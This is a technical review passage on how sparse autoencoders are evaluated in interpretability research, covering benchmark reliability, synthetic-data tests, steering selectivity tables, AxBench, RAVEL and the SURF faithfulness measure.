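Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four variants. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On several other scores, a different variant came out best with each seed. Rankings from different scores were also nearly uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed much more.

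Chanin expected a good score to rise as an SAE trains. However, SCR and TPP both fell during training when the evaluator removed 500 latents, and SCR also fell for two of four SAEs when the evaluator removed 10, its standard setting. This suggests that the tests may be flawed but doesn't prove it, because a valid score could also fall if training made the latents worse. That is possible because training rewards reconstruction, and the artificial data show that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features.

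**Comparing with known quality.** The third check avoids this problem. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, built artificial versions of three tests, and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and the SAEs' true MCC:

| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
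| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP scores had no relation to SAE quality at the standard setting of 10 removed latents. They were more closely related to quality when the tested features were among the 12,288 rarest, which the SAEs were not expected to represent. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents removed, but it gives higher scores to worse SAEs when more are removed. On variants of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

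Chanin also built a perfect SAE, or oracle, with the exact directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked this oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the oracle perfectly represented every feature in the SCR tasks. One possible reason is that the test always removes ten latents. In the oracle, one latent can hold the whole unwanted concept, so removing nine others may do damage. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

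Sparse probing did best overall, and sae-probes was the most reliable version in the first two checks. Sae-probes uses 113 natural-text datasets, so Chanin could not run it on artificial activations and used a similar test with 92 artificial tasks. That test did not distinguish well between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

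Probing also doesn't test the directions of an SAE's latents. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents of a real SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The score for written descriptions didn't change either, but RAVEL's fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good probing score is thus evidence that latents activate at the right times, but using their directions for steering requires a different test.

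### Do artificial features assume what is in question?

All these experiments assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. It is an open question whether real networks work this way, so one could object that the artificial data have the answer built in. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs rest on the same assumption. An SAE that fails even when the assumption is true by design is unlikely to work in a real network, and its failures in real networks can't all be blamed on the assumption being false.

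This reply works only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one in other ways, and Korznikov and colleagues' task may well be harder. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to read k active features out of d grows in proportion to k log(d/k). For 20 out of 3,200, using natural logarithms, this is about 101 before an unknown constant factor, and the data had 100 dimensions. For SynthSAEBench it is about 210, and the data had 768, so task difficulty is a less plausible explanation for failures there. Still, TopK found nearly all the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' task when they were equally common, so the other types did not fail because the task was impossible.

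Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure. TopK recovered the artificial features almost perfectly but showed no clear advantage on Gemma, where partly random versions again came close to matching the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the near-perfect recovery to the simplicity of the artificial data.

The objection that features are assumed to be independent applies to their data but not to SynthSAEBench. Both still assume one straight direction per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) drops that assumption, using 48 known features shaped as circles, spheres, spirals and other forms. A circle needs at least two directions, so no single latent can represent it. TopK SAEs captured these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity, but at other levels the researchers could still recover the structure from the SAE after training.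 A search for one latent per feature would have counted many of these cases as failures.

### Between artificial data and language models

Board games offer a compromise, because the network learns its own representation but the labels are exact. Shi and colleagues report that in Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for board reconstruction, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the trained network. Most of the result therefore comes from what the network learned.

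A high score can have a trivial cause. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction score was still 0.52. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares lowered it to 0.01. Probes on a random network also scored 0.89 for the right to castle, which is related to the number of moves played. Even linear probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, so the network may not represent all 15.

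With ordinary language, researchers can choose a task narrow enough that they know which properties matter. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which the language model GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives something. Because the sentences follow a template, the researchers could label the relevant properties, such as the names and their order, and build a supervised dictionary of directions for them as a standard for judging SAEs. They tested whether changing a few latents had the same effect on the model's answer as swapping in the activations from a different sentence. An SAE with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones, a clearer separation than Korznikov and colleagues found with general benchmarks.

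## Checking that changing one concept leaves the others alone

A latent's activation can match one label perfectly, yet increasing it can still change several concepts. Correlations, probes and F1 scores use only the activation, while the effect of steering also depends on the latent's direction and how later layers process it.

Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ for tense and x₂ for sentiment, which vary independently. An SAE represents them with two latents (which can be negative here, to keep the arithmetic simple):

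| Latent | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | x₂ − 0.5x₁ | (0, 1) |

The two latents' contributions add up to (x₁, x₂), so the SAE reconstructs the layer exactly. Latent 1 correlates perfectly with tense and not at all with sentiment. But raising it by 4 adds (4, 2) to the layer, so sentiment shifts half as much as tense. On ordinary sentences, latent 2 cancels latent 1's contribution to sentiment. Steering changes only latent 1, so the shift in sentiment remains.

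An intervention test can find such side effects:

1. Run the network normally and record how strongly its output shows each labelled concept.
2. Set one latent to a new value, leave the other latents alone, and run the later layers again.
3. Write the change in every labelled concept into one row of a table.
4. Repeat with the latent for each of the other concepts.

Ideally, each latent has a large effect on its own concept and almost none on the others. Alternative values of the same concept are an exception, because "present" has to become less likely when "past" becomes more likely.

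### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues ran this test on latents they had also scored in the usual ways. Their grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The sentences vary in four concepts, which have 11 values in total: two voices, two tenses, three sentiments and four domains. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is in the passive voice and past tense, has neutral sentiment, and belongs to the news domain.

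In the main experiments, the researchers trained the SAEs on data that linked science with positive sentiment, at correlations from 0 to 1, and tested them on sentences without the link.

Most SAE types, including ReLU and Top-K, used the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between two sentences' activations, used the last layer. Linear probes trained on the labels served as an upper reference.

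The probes' MCC began to fall once the correlation in the training data passed 0.5, but it stayed much higher than any SAE's until the correlation reached about 0.9. The shift autoencoders' scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1.0, as the theory behind them predicts. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the grammar's sentences. Probes were clearly the better choice for someone who already knows which concepts to look for.

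On DCI-ES, the SAEs fell short only on completeness. With the ReLU type, a probe was still improving at 50 latents, while about ten were enough for the other types. Because a single latent carried only part of a concept, Mueller and colleagues expected that if steering failed, it would be because its effects were too weak, not because it changed other concepts.

### Reading the table of effects

For each value, they steered the latent that correlated with it most, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, so that reconstruction errors could not cause the changes. A new probe on the network's last layer measured how much each value's log-odds changed. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise of 4 takes a probability from 25% to about 95%.)

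Here is one row of an invented table, for the latent that correlates best with "science":

| Value | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Science | +4.0 |
| Active / passive | +0.3 / −0.3 |
| Past / present | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| Positive / neutral / negative | +1.8 / −0.6 / −1.0 |

Selectivity measures how far a latent moves its own value compared with the values of other concepts. It ignores signs and leaves out the other domains:

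selectivity = 4.0 / (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.6 + 1.0) = 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.80.

Independence uses the column instead of the row. It compares the science latent's effect on "science" with the effects of the other concepts' latents on "science". If those seven latents, steered one at a time, shift "science" by a total of 10, independence is 4.0/10 = 0.40.

The denominator excludes the target's own effect, so both scores can exceed 1. They also depend on how many values the table has, so scores from tables of different sizes aren't comparable. For example, a latent that moved everything equally would have a selectivity of 1/7 for a domain and 1/9 for a voice or tense. The formula also drops the signs, so a latent that strongly suppressed its own concept would look as selective as one that strengthened it.

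The average scores were:

| SAE type | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
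| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

With about eight other values in the denominator, a selectivity of 0.84 means that a typical unrelated value moved about 15% as far as the target. At 0.25, it moved half as far. The prediction was wrong on both counts, because the latents were strong enough that steering usually raised the intended concept, but they weren't selective.

Mueller and colleagues take the best individual scores, such as 1.01 for selectivity with Top-K on Pythia, as a sign that the SAEs recovered at least one concept selectively. This reading is generous, because at 1.01 the unrelated values together still moved about as far as the target.

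Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. Increasing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered both Top-K scores on Pythia but raised both on Gemma. The ReLU results may be due more to poor sparsity. Around half of the ReLU SAEs' latents were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% (Pythia) and 0.6% (Gemma) for Top-K. The ReLU results are therefore weak evidence about the much sparser SAEs that most researchers use.

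The main table also uses a single steering strength, five times the maximum. The network never reaches that level on the training sentences, so some side effects could come from steering too strongly. The last-layer probe could also cause errors. On ordinary activations, it had high accuracy on its own concept and chance accuracy on the others, but it wasn't tested on steered activations. All four concepts were categorical, so the results may not apply to continuous ones.

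### Effects that add up but still spread

The side effects may occur because latents interfere with each other. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two latents separately, adding up the changes, and comparing the sum with the change from steering both at once. If the science latent raises the log-odds of "positive" by 1.8 and the sentiment latent raises them by 3.0, steering both should raise them by 4.8. A result of 3.5 would mean the two interact.

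They used five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type in both networks. They call such latents disjoint.

Disjoint latents can still each affect many concepts. In the example at the start of this section, raising latent 1 by 4 adds (4, 2), and raising latent 2 by 3 adds (0, 3). Raising both adds (4, 5), the sum of the two effects, but latent 1 still changes sentiment. Additivity lets a researcher predict the effect of combining changes, but it doesn't ensure that any of those changes affects only one concept.

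The architecture of these networks makes additivity likely. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a vector added in the middle also reaches the last layer directly, where a linear probe reads it. If later layers contribute little else, the effects on the probe must roughly add up, and the vector will affect every concept whose probe direction it overlaps. Additivity is close to automatic for the shift autoencoders because they work on the last layer, so there are no later layers in which two latents could interact.

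### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Another explanation is that researchers steer the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which push the model towards certain words. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that a latent's direction promotes most, by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into words.

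The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they steer the latent strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute (1 − r/V) × p, and the score is how much steering raises this value. Any likely token ranks near the top, so 1 − r/V is close to 1 and the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

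Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between scored low on both. One early latent responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but steering it strongly only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

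Choosing latents by their effect did not remove the side effects, which suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. Mueller and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by the gradient of the last-layer probe, which estimates how much the latent contributes to a concept, and steered the latent with the highest average. Steering effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Anyone who also wants selective steering has to measure the other concepts while choosing latents.

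*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, also shows that a method's success at detecting a concept is little evidence that it can control that concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

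| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Prompting steered better than every method that changes activations, and LoRA, which retrains the model through a small number of added weights, scored 0.615. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' results partly reflect poor automatic descriptions of the latents. Their ratings can reveal steering that damages an answer, but they don't measure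 whether other labelled concepts changed, so a sentence that changed from past to present tense could still get full marks.

Arad and colleagues reran the test on Gemma-2-9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Filtering accounts for only part of the increase, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. It multiplied their scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods' scores include all the concepts.

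In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that latents that detect a concept well can steer a model well after all. They matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, although prompting still worked better. Selecting latents without the output score made only a modest difference.

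The choice of concepts may explain the conflict with Arad and colleagues. A post about baseball usually stays about baseball, so one latent can both detect the topic and promote it in the next words. The same may not be true of grammatical properties. Simple tags also made the task easier in general, since prompting scored better on them too.

Steering one latent may also be the wrong approach when a concept is spread over ten latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to steer. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the concept worked about equally well, which suggests adding the latents that a concept is split across to the set.

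### Swapping one fact about a city

Setting a latent to five times its maximum creates a state that never occurs when the network processes real inputs. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by copying values from a real input. The benchmark covers five kinds of entities with known attributes, including 3,552 cities labeled with their country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. It mainly keeps prompts that the model answers correctly.

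To test a supposed "continent" feature, they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value. They then put this value into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. With the same swap, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to French. The two scores are:

- Cause: how often the target attribute changes to the other entity's value.
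- Iso: how often the remaining attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes.

The Disentangle score is their average. On Llama2-7B, with entities held out of training, it was 40.5% for swapping all the activations at the chosen position, 48.6% for an SAE, and 60.1% for multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS). MDAS learns a small set of directions by training on the swaps, with an objective that rewards both changing the target and preserving everything else.

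An intervention that does nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, so it scores about 50%, slightly more than the SAE. Papers should therefore always report Cause and Iso alongside their average. The SAE scored low partly because it couldn't reconstruct the activations exactly, and Huang and colleagues, unlike Mueller and colleagues, did not add the missing part back.

Chanin found something similar when rerunning RAVEL five times on a later SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the standard deviation for Cause alone was 0.019. If the combined score is a plain average, Iso must have moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction each time. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same combined score even though one changes the target attribute more often and the other changes the remaining attributes less often.

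Country and language stayed linked under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude. MDAS, which uses a reward for preserving other attributes, separated continent and time zone well. Without that reward, intervening on the directions for "continent" also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

A perfect score may not be the right goal. A city's country determines its continent, so Paris can't be in Japan and still be in Europe. A model that also updates the continent may be reasoning correctly, but RAVEL counts this as a failure of isolation. Before running the test, an evaluator should list which attributes ought to change together, then report those pairs separately.

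### Whether the concepts account for the prediction

A table of effects may show that changing one concept leaves the others in the table alone, but the prediction may depend mostly on something the table omits. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja test whether the concepts that an unsupervised method discovers are enough to reproduce an image network's outputs.

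A common test deletes the most important concepts and checks whether accuracy drops. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it, may disturb other concepts, and can create activations unlike those of any real image, where the network behaves unpredictably. Their alternative, SURF, leaves the activations unchanged. For a given class, it multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by the concept's importance in the explanation, adds up the results, and compares the total with the network's output for that class.

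One of the two measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities and those reproduced from the concepts. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the concepts give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2, even though the first class is the most probable in both cases.

SURF and two older measures were first tested on three explanations of known quality. The best possible explanation used the network's own final weights as concepts, the second used random importances, and the third used both random importances and random concepts. One older measure gave a perfect score despite random importances, because it never uses them. A version of the other, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, matched the network's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the completely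 random one. SURF ranked all three explanations correctly, though it could hardly fail on the perfect one, for which its weighted sum is exact by design.

They then evaluated seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. Four of the results were:

| Method | Same top class as the network | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
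| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

The SAE did best, but its concepts still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. ICE almost always reproduced the top class while getting most of the remaining distribution wrong, so agreement on the top class is a poor test. A leftover component that users can't interpret and never see also raised the scores of HU-MCD and ICE. Most of the methods extract concepts from images of one class at a time, which may be why those concepts describe other classes poorly.

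SURF works only at the last layer, where the network's output is a weighted sum of activations. The steps after earlier layers are nonlinear, so even a complete set of concepts could fail a linear test. For those layers, a researcher still has to change the concepts and measure the effect.
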